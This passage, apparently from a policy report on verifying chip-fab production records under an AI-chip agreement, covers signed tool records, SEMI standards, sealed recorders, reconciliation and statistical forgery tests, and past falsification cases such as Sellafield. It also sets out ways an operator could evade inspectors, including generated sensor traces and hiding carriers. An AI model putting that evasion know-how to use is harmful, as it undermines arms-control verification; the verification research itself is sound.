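Sending a message therefore took about 0.8 milliseconds longer, and receiving one took a little under 0.4 milliseconds longer. Each message grew by 32 bytes, or about 3% for a one-kilobyte message. If the invented fab sent each of its 116 million monthly entries as a separate message, the scheme would add 3.7 gigabytes of traffic and about 38 hours of computing a month, spread over every tool and server in the building.

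The scheme would keep out an intruder, but it gives inspectors almost no assurance because the tool and the factory software share the same key. The factory software could invent a message, attach a valid tag and present it as the tool's. The scheme also leaves message headers readable and does not protect control messages that have no contents, so a forged disconnection would probably still succeed.

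With digital signatures, the two ends no longer share a key. *SECS/GEMsec* (Laghari, Manickam and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme in which each sender signs its messages, and reports that it stopped untrusted devices from connecting, discarded forged messages and defeated the denial-of-service, replay and false-data attacks. *ES-SECS/GEM* (Laghari, Manickam and colleagues, 2023) claims that a later design had the shortest processing time and lowest message overhead of the schemes compared. A common modern signature takes 64 bytes, so even a basic version would add only twice as much traffic as AES-GCM does. Nobody outside this group of researchers appears to have published a test of the schemes on working fab tools.

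A signed message can be trusted only if the private key is protected. If the key is a file on the tool's computer, an administrator can copy it to a PC that imitates the tool and produces valid signatures. The key would have to stay in a security chip that the operator could not open or use to sign false records.

### What SEMI's standards require

SEMI's *Specification for Cybersecurity of Fab Equipment* (2022), or E187, is one of its three published standards on the security of fab tools. It covers operating systems, network security, malware protection, and security monitoring. Padmanabhan's *New SEMI White Paper Offers Guidance on SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Standard Compliance* lists log management among the standard's 12 core requirements. DIGITIMES's *SEMI releases cybersecurity reference architecture for semiconductor manufacturing environment* reports that the compliance checklist includes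 complete event logs and a minimum storage time. These logs help a fab investigate an intrusion. Complete logs are useful to inspectors too, but these requirements would not stop the logs' owner from editing them. E187 also applies only to computers that run Windows or Linux. It excludes the programmable controllers that typically operate valves, heaters and motors, so an operator could alter those controllers without breaching the standard.

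E188 deals with keeping malware out of tools during delivery, field service and patching, not with production records. Its future is doubtful. The chipmakers that buy tools have withdrawn their support, according to PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Spring 2026 Update* (2026).

Under E191, the newest of the three, each computer that a toolmaker supplies reports its identity and its operating system's maker, name, version and build number. SEMI has since added installed updates and components. A further proposal would add running programs, open network ports, user accounts, driver versions and the computer's basic start-up software, though PDF Solutions calls support for it uncertain. An inspector looking for altered tool software would want all of this. But the suspect computer writes the report itself, and the report is unsigned. SEMI's *Specification for Computing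 Device Cybersecurity Status Reporting* also excludes computers that the factory supplies, such as the MES.

None of the three standards requires a tool to sign its production records. The project closest to such a requirement would protect SECS/GEM messages with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web connections. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025) describes the project, which SEMI approved in October 2025 and hoped to finish by February 2026. The first ballot was a rough draft meant to bring out disagreements, according to PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Winter 2026 Update* (2026). The next version failed in the spring on a procedural point, although members largely agreed on the technical approach. The committee meets again on 13 October 2026.

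TLS would make forgery much harder for an intruder but would do little for an inspector. The two ends use certificates to identify each other when they connect, then protect the messages with temporary keys that both hold. As with a tag in Jaisan and colleagues' scheme, a saved conversation proves nothing to a third party, because either end could have forged the messages.

### A sealed recorder on the data link

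Inspectors could attach their own recorder to a network tap. A tap copies the traffic on a cable but cannot send anything, so it could not disturb production. The recorder would number each message, timestamp it from its own clock, and add it to a Merkle tree whose root it signed every hour. To protect the operator's secrets, it could send only the signed roots outside and leave the messages with the operator. An inspector who later asked for the messages from a particular night could check them against the roots.

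The recorder has to be installed at the tool. If it were in the server room, the operator could use a PC somewhere along the cable to imitate the tool, and the recorder would sign the PC's messages. A sealed connector at the tool's own network port would prevent this, provided inspectors also checked the tool for other ports. Inspectors might begin with the lithography tools, because those tools handle the masks. The invented fab would need about 27 of them to expose its lots, if each was busy 90% of the time.

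If the connection uses TLS, a recorder that only listens cannot work out the temporary keys, so it would sign unreadable data. Inspectors would need either the keys to past connections, which the operator might claim not to have kept, or a separate connection on which the tool reports directly to the recorder. The interface that fabs use for bulk sensor data allows several programs to connect at once. The operator could withdraw the recorder's permission, but inspectors would notice immediately.

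Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses "authentication" to mean measures that assure inspectors that information came from a known source and has not been altered or replaced. The IAEA's own surveillance cameras sit in sealed housings and digitally sign each image before it leaves. At some plants the agency also uses data from the operator's instruments, such as scales, or from instruments it shares with national authorities. Inspectors then try to collect the signal as close to the sensor as possible, protect the cable and cabinets with seals, and test the instrument with their own reference items. To pass that test with a rigged scale, an operator would have to make it weigh the inspectors' reference item correctly and a container of uranium incorrectly.

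Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and European nuclear inspectors have also worked on a similar recorder for nuclear plants. Their Enhanced Data Authentication System copies data from the operator's instrument, signs the copy for inspectors and lets the original continue to the operator's computer.

The comparison with a scale is encouraging but imperfect. A scale reports one number, which inspectors can test with a known weight. A fab tool reports thousands of values, and the one that matters most to an agreement on AI chips, the pattern on the mask, reaches the factory software only as an identity code. Inspectors could run a similar test by supplying their own mask, sending a lot of wafers through with it, and checking that the recorder accurately logged every exposure.

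### Copies held by toolmakers

Toolmakers could give inspectors a copy of a tool's records without any new equipment on the factory floor, because many already monitor their tools remotely to diagnose faults and plan maintenance. The data leave the fab soon after the tool writes them, often for another country. Lithography suppliers may also have a financial reason to keep accurate records. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary that makes the lasers in many lithography tools, has offered service plans priced by the number of light pulses, so the accuracy of its pulse counts affects its income.

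A toolmaker could send witnesses a daily fingerprint of the data it received from each fab and open particular records only when inspectors found a discrepancy, so inspectors would not need to see all the data. The toolmaker would also know which software version it installed and when its engineers visited.

But coverage would be patchy. Toolmakers collect data for maintaining their machines, which may include exposure counts and faults but not necessarily the lot or the mask. They promise their customers confidentiality and depend on them for sales, so they would want a legal duty to cooperate before sharing data with inspectors. The operator can also disconnect the service link, and some fabs do not allow one. Export controls have already led American toolmakers to withdraw engineers from some Chinese fabs, and a state that planned to cheat could buy tools from its own manufacturers. In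 the fabs that inspectors worried about most, the toolmaker's copy might be missing or controlled by the government under inspection.

The table shows which of the operator's methods each kind of capture would expose if it worked as intended.

| Capture point | Later edits or a second set of books | Imitation tool on a PC | Altered tool software | Tool run offline | AI chip under a cover product |
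|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security chip in the tool | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the chip also hashes the software | Yes, if the chip keeps signing | No |
| Signed messages | Yes, if inspectors hold copies or fingerprints | Yes, unless the operator has the key | No | No | No |
| Sealed recorder | Yes | Yes, if it is at the tool's own port | No | Only as a silence | No |
| Toolmaker's copy | For the data it includes | Probably | Perhaps, if the toolmaker checks versions | Perhaps, if the service link stays on | No |

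The last column is the most troubling because a cover product is probably also the operator's best method. A signing chip, signed messages or a sealed recorder would preserve the mask's identity code, and a toolmaker's copy might too, but even if the code is accurate, the declaration explaining it can be false.

### Keys, old tools and software updates

If a security chip creates its own private key, no person has to hold that key. Somebody still has to confirm that a particular public key belongs to the chip in tool LT07. If the operator did this, it could register a key from a PC in its own laboratory instead. Inspectors should therefore read the public key from the chip themselves when they install the chip, then seal it in place.

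A government that distrusts the operator may also distrust whoever designed the signing chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses this problem for the security processors on AI chips, citing the suspicion that the U.S. National Security Agency planted a weakness in a published standard for generating random numbers. A signing chip uses random numbers to create its key, so anybody who could predict them could forge its signatures. The paper suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the device locking if their outputs differ. In a fab, two chips could both sign each record, and a forger would have to compromise both. The two sides would still need an enclosure they both trusted, or one enclosure inside another, and physical protection is a less developed science than cryptography.

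Old tools are a bigger practical obstacle than keys. SECS/GEM has changed so little that factory software written in 2000 can communicate with a tool built in 2025, according to SEMI's project form. Fabs therefore have little reason to replace working equipment, and some of it runs operating systems that nobody can update. A small external box could sign the messages from such a tool. It would have the same strengths and weaknesses as a sealed recorder, because its signature could only confirm what arrived on the cable.

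Software updates complicate the check on the program itself. Suppose the fab's 500 tools belong to 60 models, and toolmakers update each model four times a year. Inspectors would need 240 new approved hashes a year, and more if settings at each site affected the result. Those hashes should come from the toolmakers, since a hash from the operator would repeat the flaw in the *Fab Forensics* design. The operator might install an urgent security patch before inspectors received its hash, so some tools running legitimate software would fail the check every month. If inspectors got used to such failures, the operator could install altered software and claim it was a patch.

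### Offline tools and false inputs

A recorder on the cable receives nothing from an offline tool, but a gap in its recording would prove little on its own. At the invented fab, the hidden lithography passes need 175 hours a month, or about six and a half hours on each of the 27 lithography tools. If every tool is busy 90% of the time, the operator has another 72 hours a month on each one in which to hide those passes.

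A security chip inside the tool could do better, because an offline tool still tracks its wafers. The chip could number each signed entry in sequence and keep signing while the tool was disconnected. The operator could not drop the entries for a hidden lot without leaving a gap in the numbering, and could not fill the gap without the signing key. To stop the operator from withholding the most recent entries, the chip would also have to sign a brief message at fixed intervals, even when the tool was idle. After a power failure, the first new entry should give the last number used before the failure. The operator might claim that the chip had broken, so an agreement would have to say how quickly inspectors could replace it and whether the tool could run in the meantime.

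Signing a tool's records does not protect them against false inputs. If a lithography tool reads a false label on a mask pod, it will record the false mask number with a valid signature. An operator could also disconnect a sensor and feed the tool a recording of an earlier, permitted process. The IAEA's remedy for a doctored scale would help with the sensor, because the recording would not match a test wafer that inspectors had prepared themselves. It would not help with the label, because the operator can change it whenever inspectors are away.

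### Locking tools to approved masks

As a more drastic step than recording, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests locking the tools in fabs that make security processors to one approved design. The proposal would also register fabs and their tools, and inspectors would make random visits to check that each tool was still on its registered production line.

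A fab with many customers could ask inspectors to approve each new mask once, instead of asking permission at every change of product. The lithography tools would then accept any approved mask without delay. If the hypothetical fab introduced 50 new products a month, with 70 masks each, inspectors would have to approve 3,500 masks a month.

The lock would have to check the mask's pattern, because an operator could open a lock that checked only the code on the pod by swapping the label. Lithography tools align a mask by a few marks and do not normally examine the rest of it. Mask inspection tools scan the whole pattern for defects, so a security chip in one of them could sign a digest of the shapes, much as Bloom and colleagues propose for the mask printer. The operator could still exchange masks between inspection and exposure, unless the pod had a seal that only the inspection tool and the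 lithography tool could open. The digest would confirm only that a mask was the approved one, so inspectors would still have to establish, when approving it, that it did not belong to an AI chip.

Under this arrangement, a cover product would have to pass an examination of its masks, which none of the recording methods requires. But locks would be hard to negotiate. A faulty lock would stop a lithography tool that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas inspectors would only lose some evidence if a signing chip failed. A government would also worry that rivals could withhold approvals to slow its chip industry. The same 2025 work describes a similar concern about AI chips, that one bloc could build hidden flaws into a licensing mechanism and use them to restrict another's chips. Signed records don't create these risks, so states would probably accept them much sooner than locks.

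## Finding false records by comparing independent ones

One hidden lot creates about 58,000 entries in several systems, and an operator that changes some of them has to make the others agree. Inspectors can look for disagreements without new hardware, but the value of this check depends on how independent the records are. Agreement between the lot history and the process jobs is weak evidence that they are accurate, because both sit in the MES, where one administrator can change them. Agreement between the lot history and a transport log that other staff maintain is stronger evidence, and agreement with a sealed recorder or a toolmaker's copy is the strongest.

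### Counting wafers and tool hours

Wafers do not appear or vanish inside a tool. Over any period,

wafers inside at the start + wafers in = wafers out + wafers inside at the end.

The wafer counts in the Bosch lot history are enough for this test. Suppose an etching tool holds 25 wafers at midnight, takes in 1,200 during the day, releases 1,225 and is empty at the next midnight. If an administrator had deleted the arrival of a hidden lot but not its departure, the records would show the tool releasing 25 wafers that it never received. Deleting both entries would leave the sum intact, so the test detects only incomplete deletions.

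The same sum for the whole building is harder to falsify, because some of the figures are kept outside the production databases. The blank wafers the fab bought, plus those already on the floor, must equal the wafers it shipped, scrapped or still holds. On an average day in 2018, according to Manafzadeh Dizbin, 46.1 lots entered the Bosch line and 45.9 left it. Over a year the difference is roughly 70 lots, which an inspector would expect to find as scrap or extra work in progress. Inspectors have to count wafers rather than lots, because fabs split and merge lots to spread work across tools. *A Reference Model and Patterns for Production Event Data Enrichment* gives rules for following products through these changes. One rule assigns every event before a split to each resulting lot, and it applies again at the next split.

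Tool time has to balance too:

busy time = recorded processing + cleaning + test wafers + other explained time.

In the invented fab, the declared lots keep the lithography tools busy for 17,500 hours a month and the hidden lots add 175. Inspectors who compared monthly totals would need figures accurate to better than 1%, and real figures are less accurate than that. Bosch's processing times run from a lot's entry to its exit, so they can include loading, unloading and waiting in a buffer inside the tool. Some tools also work on several lots at once. If one lot is in a tool from 10:00 to 10:40 and another from 10:25 to 11:05, their times add up to 80 minutes, but the tool was busy for only 65. Adding the two times would overstate the tool's busy time by 15 minutes, enough to hide two lithography passes.

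Matching individual intervals is better than comparing monthly totals. Each time a tool changes to busy, a job, a cleaning or a test should start at about the same moment. A busy period of seven and a half minutes with no matching record stands out even if the monthly total looks normal. Inspectors can also use alarms. The rules in *A Reference Model* link each alarm and repair to the lot that was in the machine at the time, so that engineers can trace the causes of defects. If a tool raised an alarm about a misaligned wafer when the lot history shows the tool was empty, an inspector could ask which wafer caused the alarm.

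The operator could explain the busy period with a false record of a chamber clean if it also falsified the sensor traces. It could also keep a second set of books showing the tool as idle, but this would fail if inspectors obtained the state log from someone other than the operator.

### Wafers in two places and exposures without a mask

Software can sort each wafer's recorded movements by time and flag any that put it in two tools at once or have it travelling faster than a vehicle could carry it.

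This test is mainly useful against an operator that records hidden work under declared lots. If staff log a hidden exposure from 14:00 to 14:08 as rework on a declared lot that was in a furnace until 14:30, the exposure and furnace records contradict each other. A careful operator would pick a lot that was waiting, and would have many to choose from, since half of the Bosch lots spent more than 70% of their time in queues. But the transport log would still show that lot's carrier on a storage shelf, with no trip to the lithography tool. To hide all 1,400 monthly passes as rework, the operator would have to invent 2,800 journeys, each by a vehicle that was free at the time.

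Every exposure also needs a photomask. A mask can stay in position for several lots, so an inspector should look for the last mask movement before each lot's exposure began, rather than expecting one movement per lot. *A Reference Model* has the same rule for machines in general, linking the start of a job to the last tool change before it.

A mask's usage count allows a stricter test. The largest AI chips nearly fill the area that a lithography tool exposes at once, so a wafer with 60 of them takes about 60 exposures per mask, and a lot of 25 wafers takes 1,500. Suppose an agreement permits the hypothetical fab to make 30 lots of an AI chip a month. Each mask should then gain 45,000 exposures, plus some for rework and tests. If the operator used the same masks for its 20 hidden lots, each mask would gain another 30,000. The hidden lots would therefore raise the mask's count by 67%, but the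 lithography tools' hours by only 1%. Comparing small groups of records helps inspectors a great deal because a hidden run is a larger share of the total.

A cover product passes all of these tests, because only its declaration is false. Inspectors would have to compare the declaration with the records. If the operator says that a product code stands for a smartphone chip made 500 to a wafer, the wafer maps should show 500 chips.

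### Checking a lot against its declared route

Inspectors can also check whether a lot went through the steps its product requires. This is conformance checking, a task in process mining, the field that reconstructs business and factory processes from event records. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), every conformance checking technique needs an event log and a process model, which is a set of rules the process should follow. The software lists where each lot's record departs from the model and calculates a fitness score for each lot and for the whole log.

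Some techniques test separate rules, such as "measure after every exposure". Others replay the log on a diagram of the process, moving markers from step to step and counting how often a marker is missing or left over. *Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics* (2022) calls a third family, alignments, the state of the art. Alignment software pairs the steps in the log with the steps in the process model, adds a penalty for each step that appears in only one of them, and chooses the pairing with the lowest total penalty. In the invented example below, the lot skipped a measurement and went through a deposition that is not on its route.

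| Required by the route | Recorded for the lot | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | Coat | 0 |
| Expose | Expose | 0 |
| Develop | Develop | 0 |
| Measure | none | 1 |
| Etch | Etch | 0 |
| none | Deposit | 1 |
| Strip coating | Strip coating | 0 |

A common fitness score is one minus the number of deviations divided by the number there would be if no steps matched. With six required and six recorded steps, that maximum is 12, so a lot with two deviations scores 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. Two deviations in a lot with 1,000 required and 1,000 recorded steps would give 0.999. Inspectors should therefore read the list of deviations and largely ignore the score.

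*Removing Operational Friction Using Process Mining* (2021) tested alignments on a simulated production line. The simulation had no deviations, so the researchers altered some stations to create them. The software easily found these deviations, including a missing visit to station SA7, which should have come between SA6 and SA8. This was a mild test, because the researchers knew the correct process and nobody was trying to hide anything.

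Real fabs are more complicated. The 22 Seagate lots followed seven routes, made up of 57 kinds of step at 143 positions, and every lot returned to the same kinds of step several times. An entry with only the word "expose" could therefore belong to many places on the route, so the software also needs the layer, which Bosch's records include. The process model also has to allow for extra inspections and rework, or every honestly recorded lot would fail. But if it allows unlimited rework, hidden lithography passes will fit the model too.

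Conformance checking would probably expose a hidden lot labelled as test wafers, since test wafers never go through 70 layers. It would also find steps that staff ran offline and forgot to type in. A cover product would pass the check, because the operator writes both its route and its records. Inspectors could compare that route with the routes of other products made on the same process. An AI chip may need more layers of wiring than a smartphone chip, though an operator might be able to design around that.

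*Conformance checking* (Dunzer and Matzner, 2020) reviews techniques from 37 publications and finds that they concentrate on the order of steps and neglect how long each step took and who did it. Such techniques would pass a forged lot history with every step in the right order, even if it showed 25 wafers being exposed in two seconds. Inspectors would have to add their own time limits for each recipe.

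### Tests for invented numbers

An operator can make records agree by inventing the missing ones. It can describe real wafers falsely without inventing anything, but it has to invent data if staff run exposures offline and type in the times, or if a PC imitates a tool. In those cases, inspectors can look for signs of invention in the numbers.

The easiest way to invent a measurement is to copy a real one, as staff at the British nuclear company BNFL did in the 1990s. Identical sensor traces are much more suspicious than identical processing times, which prove nothing because a tool that needs 450 seconds for a lot will record 450 seconds again and again. If each trace has 300 readings, and random noise makes the last digit of each reading equally likely to be any of the ten digits, two genuine traces would match by chance with a probability of at most 10^-300. Software can find exact copies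 among 2 million traces without comparing all two trillion pairs, by hashing each trace and sorting the hashes so that copies end up side by side.

A forger could add a little noise to each copy so that the hashes differ. Inspectors would then subtract the average trace for the recipe and compare what is left. Genuine traces share the recipe's general shape but should have unrelated noise, whereas a copy keeps much of the original's noise. Databases occasionally store the same file twice, so some duplicates will not be forgeries.

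People are also poor at inventing realistic digits. Financial auditors often test first digits, which follow a known pattern in figures that range from tens to millions. First digits are less useful in fab measurements, which stay close to a target. For example, the measured width of a line meant to be 20 nanometres will almost always begin with 1 or 2. Inspectors can learn more from the last digit, which should be close to evenly distributed if the instrument records enough decimal places.

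Suppose technicians have typed 1,000 start times by hand. Each final digit of the minutes should appear about 100 times. Instead, 0 and 5 appear 160 times each and the other eight digits 85 times each. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the ten digits:

2 × (60² / 100) + 8 × (15² / 100) = 72 + 18 = 90.

Evenly distributed digits would give a value above 21.7 only 1% of the time, so these digits are not evenly distributed. Honest technicians also round to the nearest five minutes, so the result shows only that people typed the times. That is still useful to know in a fab where tools normally report the times. The test would not detect false times if a program had drawn their digits at random.

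Programs that draw random numbers tend to fail a different test, because real machines have a memory. Manafzadeh Dizbin studied the processing times of 500 Bosch machines and found strong positive autocorrelation, meaning that a long time tends to follow a long time and a short one a short one. Staff run similar lots together to avoid changing recipes, some tools overlap one lot with the next, and machines wear. The usual measure is

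r = Σ (x_t − m)(x_{t+1} − m) / Σ (x_t − m)²,

where x_t is the processing time of the t-th lot and m is the average. Suppose a tool normally has an r of 0.5. A forger who drew 400 times independently from that tool's own past times would reproduce their average and spread exactly, but r would almost always fall between −0.1 and 0.1.

The Bosch data have other patterns that a forger might overlook. Staff released most new lots between 21:00 and 09:00, and the total time a lot spent in the fab was correlated with the times of the three lots released before it. A programmer who knew about any one of these patterns could write a program to imitate it. Imitating all of them together by hand is harder, but software can now learn them from examples.

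### Sensor data from generative models

Engineers build generators of artificial factory data because real faults are rare, which leaves companies with too few examples to train software that recognises them. Singh and Ganapathy (2026), in *LLMs as Master Forgers*, fine-tuned language models on manufacturing process instructions and had them produce sensor series. They report that these series were closer to real data than those of two older methods and improved the training of a fault detector. *FaultDiffusion* (2025) learns normal operation first and then needs only a few examples of each fault. This would also help a forger, because a month of records without any faults would look strange.

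Checking whether records obey physics, for example whether a recorded pressure follows from the gas flow, might not catch a forger. *Physics-informed Diffusion Generative Model for Time-Series Data Synthesis in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a generator that applies physical laws at every stage of producing a series, and reports that it needs 10 to 20 times less training data than earlier methods. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) compared five families of generator on real sensor data and found that flow matching was strong in most settings and that quality generally improved with scale. A shortage of data limits most users of these tools, but an operator has years of genuine traces from the machines it wants to imitate.

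*Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) argues that artificial data stay tied to the data used to train the generator. When a fab changes its supplier of a consumable or a chamber part wears, the artificial data do not reflect the resulting shift in real measurements. The paper discusses this effect in fault detectors that score well on benchmarks and then fail in production, but inspectors could also use it by checking whether each tool's traces shifted after a logged change of parts. An operator faking the traces would have to retrain its generator after every such change, which is possible but laborious across 500 tools.

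Software that detects generated time series is less advanced than the software that generates them. Soi, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Diffusion-Generated Time Series Under Generator Shift*, tested two ways to detect series made by diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in stages. They used four generators and ten public datasets on subjects such as electricity, traffic and weather. They built the detectors using one generator, and the other three were new to the detectors.

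One detector adds noise to a series and then uses the known generator to reconstruct it. A series from that generator comes back almost unchanged, while a real one comes back with larger errors. This worked well on the known generator. But when Soi and colleagues set the detector to raise false alarms on 1% of real series, it caught almost nothing from the unfamiliar generators, because each generator leaves its own kind of error. An ordinary classifier trained on real series and the known generator's output did better. It was nearly perfect on the known generator and caught an average of 57% of series from the others, though only 10% to 20% from Diffusion-TS, which made the most realistic data. The average fell as series got longer, to 45% at 128 readings, the longest length tested.

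Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series*, studied models that forecast one value at a time and use each forecast to make the next. These models favour likely values, so their output varies a little less than real data, and the variation shrinks further as they forecast from their own output. Real series do not show this shrinkage. The detector runs a series through a forecasting model and averages the model's uncertainty at successive points. A low average suggests that the series was generated. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 45% of generated series on datasets the model had seen in training and 29% on new ones. Hou and colleagues worry that people could use generated series to fake emissions readings and hide a pollution spike.

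Neither group tested data from chip tools, and Soi and colleagues always trained and tested their detectors on the same dataset, so their rates are only a rough guide to what inspectors could expect. Suppose the operator invents traces for 20,000 lot-steps a month and mixes them with 2 million real ones. A detector that catches 57% of the invented traces and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would flag 11,400 invented traces and 20,000 real ones. If it caught only 15%, it would flag 3,000 invented traces and the same 20,000 real ones.

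Grouping the alarms by lot makes it easier to find lots whose traces were all invented. A lot with genuine records and 1,000 steps would have about ten false alarms. If all its traces were invented, it would have about 150 alarms even with the weaker detector. A lot with genuine records would not come close to that number unless something had gone wrong with its data. The operator could avoid such a high count by spreading the invented traces evenly over its 2,000 declared lots. Each lot would then contain ten invented traces, which would add only one or two alarms to the usual number.

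### From the books to the floor, and from the floor to the books

All of these tests begin with records that the operator has handed over, so a sample drawn from them cannot include a lot that the operator left out. Sampling can only reveal recorded lots that are missing from the floor. This is still useful, because the operator may have recorded hidden lots as scrap and be unable to produce the wafers. To find an unrecorded lot, the inspector has to pick a carrier on the factory floor and look it up in the records. Financial auditors likewise check that recorded stock exists and, separately, that the stock on the shelves is in the accounts.

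The invented fab has about 5,050 lots in progress, of which 50 are hidden. If an inspector picks n carriers at random, the chance of meeting at least one hidden lot is approximately

1 − (1 − 50/5,050)^n.

For 300 carriers this is about 95%. The table also gives the chances for an operator that hides only four lots a month and so has about ten hidden lots on the floor at any time.

| Carriers picked | 50 hidden lots on the floor | 10 hidden lots on the floor |
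|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 300 | 95% | 46% |
| 450 | 99% | 61% |
| 1,300 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Inspectors can spread the sampling over several visits. Three monthly visits with 100 carriers each give the same 95%, provided that inspectors draw a new sample each time. Small-scale cheating takes far more effort to find, but it also yields far fewer chips.

Inspectors would pick places at random from a floor plan, including storage shelves, load ports, vehicles and the insides of tools, so that they didn't have to rely on the operator's list. At each place they would use their own reader to read the carrier's code and, preferably, the codes on the wafers. The operator would then have to supply the lot's record, with proof that it was in the log before the visit began. Otherwise, a clerk could create the record after the inspector had read the code.

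The 95% figure also applies only if the hidden lots are missing from the books. If the operator has recorded them under a cover product, the inspector will probably still pick one of their carriers but will find a matching record. Only examining the wafers would show that the record misdescribes them.

An operator that leaves the lots out of the log could copy labels from declared lots onto their carriers, so that every lookup succeeds. Inspectors who checked only that a record existed would have to pick both carriers with the same code to catch this, and the chance of that for at least one of the 50 pairs is about 16%. The log can give only one location for a lot at a given moment, so comparing that location with where the carrier was restores most of the original chance of detection. For this to work, the operator must commit to every carrier's location before the draw, and transport must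 stop during the check, or the operator could say that the carrier had just moved. The operator would lose some production each time.

Hiding carriers in a locked room is simpler. If moving one by hand takes ten minutes, five people could hide 50 in under two hours. If they moved all but five that were inside tools, a draw of 300 would have only a 27% chance of finding one. Inspectors would need to arrive with little notice and have access to every room large enough to hold carriers. Some lots also cannot wait long in storage, because certain steps must follow others quickly to prevent corrosion, so a long visit might ruin part of the hidden run.

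### Telling cheating from honest error

Honest fabs would fail many of these tests too. Rahman and colleagues found that the times in 4% of Seagate records did not add up. They attribute this to events that were missing or that different systems had logged at different times, and they left those records out of their analysis. An inspector could not leave them out, because they might include the evidence. Other companies have similar problems. For *A Reference Model*, researchers interviewed 16 professionals at 13 manufacturers, most of them in the chip industry, who complained of missing entries, different identifiers for the same thing and timestamps that did not match between systems.

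At Seagate's rate, the hypothetical fab's 2 million declared lot-steps would produce 80,000 innocent mismatches a month. Even if each of the 20,000 hidden lot-steps also caused a mismatch, four out of five mismatches would be innocent. Inspectors could not investigate 100,000 cases a month, and if an agreement treated every mismatch as a violation, no honest fab could comply.

Inspectors would have to look for clusters of exposures that match no lot. Suppose the operator has deleted the hidden lots from the lot history, but inspectors have a genuine log of mask movements. Each of the 70 masks for the hidden chip would have about 20 unmatched exposures a month. A declared mask with 20 exposures would, at a 4% error rate, have fewer than one unmatched exposure on average. If errors were independent, the chance that all 20 of its exposures would be unmatched is about 10^-28.

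Errors in a real fab are correlated. For example, a broken code reader could leave every mask at one tool unmatched for a week. But those mismatches would all be at that tool, while the mismatches from a hidden lot would move from tool to tool in the order of a production route for about 75 days. Inspectors could search for that sequence by checking whether the unmatched events fit a plausible route for a single unknown lot.

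An operator might let its record-keeping deteriorate to make hidden lots less noticeable. An agreement could therefore set a maximum error rate for each test and require the operator to fix the cause when a fab exceeded it. Seagate's 4% is a poor basis for that limit because it comes from one test, applied to 22 lots on an older type of line. Inspectors would have to measure the rates at each fab during a trial period, and compare fabs with one another in case an operator had inflated its errors from the start. If a cluster still had no innocent explanation, they could turn to evidence outside the records, such as laboratory images of sampled wafers or the fab's electricity use.

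## Past cases of false or misleading records, and how they came to light

Nobody has yet had to judge a chip fab's records under an arms agreement, but inspectors, regulators and customers have caught organisations with false records in other settings. The six cases below come from nuclear fuel, drug testing, weapons inspection and chip-making. They make detection look more reliable than it is, because the list cannot include falsifications that nobody noticed.

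| Case | Who kept the records | What was false or misleading | What exposed it | Time before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Nuclear Fuels, 1996–1999 | Shift workers at the plant | Measurements copied from earlier lots | A colleague who saw repeated numbers, then outside analysis | About three years |
| Drug makers, mostly since 2013 | Company laboratories | Failed tests deleted, change logs switched off | Inspectors at the laboratory computers, and informants | Often years |
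| Samsung, reported in 2022 | Foundry staff | Allegedly, the share of chips that worked | Reportedly, lower output than the figures implied | Unknown |
| North Korea, 1992 | The state | The amount of plutonium separated | Analysis of samples | Less than a year |
| Iraq, 1991–1995 | The state | Denial of a biological weapons programme | Foreign suppliers' sales records | About four years |
| TSMC and Huawei, 2024 | TSMC | Apparently, who the customer was | A laboratory that opened a finished processor | Probably more than a year |

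### Copied measurements at Sellafield

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, made mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides, in a small demonstration plant at Sellafield in north-west England. It sold the fuel to power companies in Switzerland, Germany and Japan. *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a briefing from POST, the British Parliament's science office, describes how the plant checked the fuel pellets, which were about a centimetre across. A laser gauge measured every pellet's diameter at three points, and the plant rejected any of the wrong size. Workers inspected the rest by eye. At the customers' request, they also re-measured about 5% by hand and typed the results into a spreadsheet. A lot contained up to 4,000 pellets, so the hand check covered up to about 200 pellets and produced up to about 600 measurements.

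According to *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry* (Thorne, 2012), some workers skipped the measuring and copied existing spreadsheets, changing the lot and batch numbers so that each copy looked like new results. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, reported on 18 February 2000 that four of the plant's five shifts had taken part to varying extents. *Safety breaches disrupt privatisation of British Nuclear Fuels* (2000), a hostile account from the World Socialist Web Site, reports that the inspectorate found that the practice had effectively been routine since 1996 and that 31 lots had probably gone unchecked.

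In one 1996 case, a minister told Parliament, somebody inadvertently deleted the accepted measurements for a German lot, and data from an earlier lot replaced them (Hansard, 2000). POST attributes the copying to the next shift, which was trying to fix the problem. Staff in a fab may face the same temptation when a connection fails and leaves a gap in a lot's history. An agreement that sets a maximum error rate should therefore let the operator report gaps below that rate without penalty, so that honest staff have no reason to fill them.

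The copying came to light on 20 August 1999, when a member of the plant's quality control team noticed similarities between the data for successive lots. Plant managers learned of it on 25 August, and on 3 September a worker admitted falsifying data. On 10 September the *Independent*, which had received a leak, told BNFL that it planned to publish the story. BNFL informed the inspectorate the same day, three weeks after its staff had spotted the problem.

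BNFL then took three more months to concede how far the copying went. It first estimated that 11 lots were affected. *Now Sellafield admits to 22 faked nuclear safety checks* (Connor, 1999) reported that by 21 September the figure was 22 of the 193 lots in a consignment still at Sellafield. BNFL said it could "categorically confirm" that an earlier consignment, then nearing Japan, contained no fuel with falsified data. However, according to another ministerial answer in Hansard, it had told the inspectorate on 10 September that it was investigating whether fuel already dispatched was also affected.

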